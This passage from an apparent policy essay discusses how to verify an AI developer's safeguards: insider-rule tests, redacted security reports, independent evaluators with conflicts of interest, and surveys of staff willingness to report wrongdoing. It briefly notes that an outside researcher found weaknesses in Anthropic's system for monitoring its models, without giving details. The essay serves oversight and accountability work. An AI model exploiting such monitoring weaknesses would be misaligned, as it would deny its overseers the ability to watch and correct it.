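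Tests are more informative. A developer could give trusted testers the same access as ordinary staff and see whether anyone notices when they break the rules. Catching all of them in 30 such tests would be good but not conclusive evidence, since a company that misses 5 per cent of attempts still has a 21 per cent chance of doing so. The testers should include people from outside the company. According to ai.rud.is, an employee of METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its models and found several new weaknesses, only some of which the company has fixed.

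Public reports are useful but incomplete. Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights, but its August report redacts caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders learned that contractors had worked for eleven months without the biological weapons filters only when Anthropic disclosed it, and most press coverage led with something else, according to The Next Web. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators regular counts of everyone with reduced safeguards. A regulator with those counts might have asked about those 50,000 people much earlier.

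Someone has to be able to understand and check these reports. Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and plans to publish, by 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments could support such work. Outside auditors can have their own interests. Three of the researchers behind the agenda by Gekker and colleagues work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations.

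None of these tests measures motive directly. To do that, an evaluator could ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they would report a bribe, a threat or a dangerous order from an executive. With the company's permission, the evaluator could also send staff fake approaches from recruiters and count how many they report. Perhaps the most revealing check would be to find everyone who raised a serious concern two years ago and see how many have been promoted, how many have left and why.
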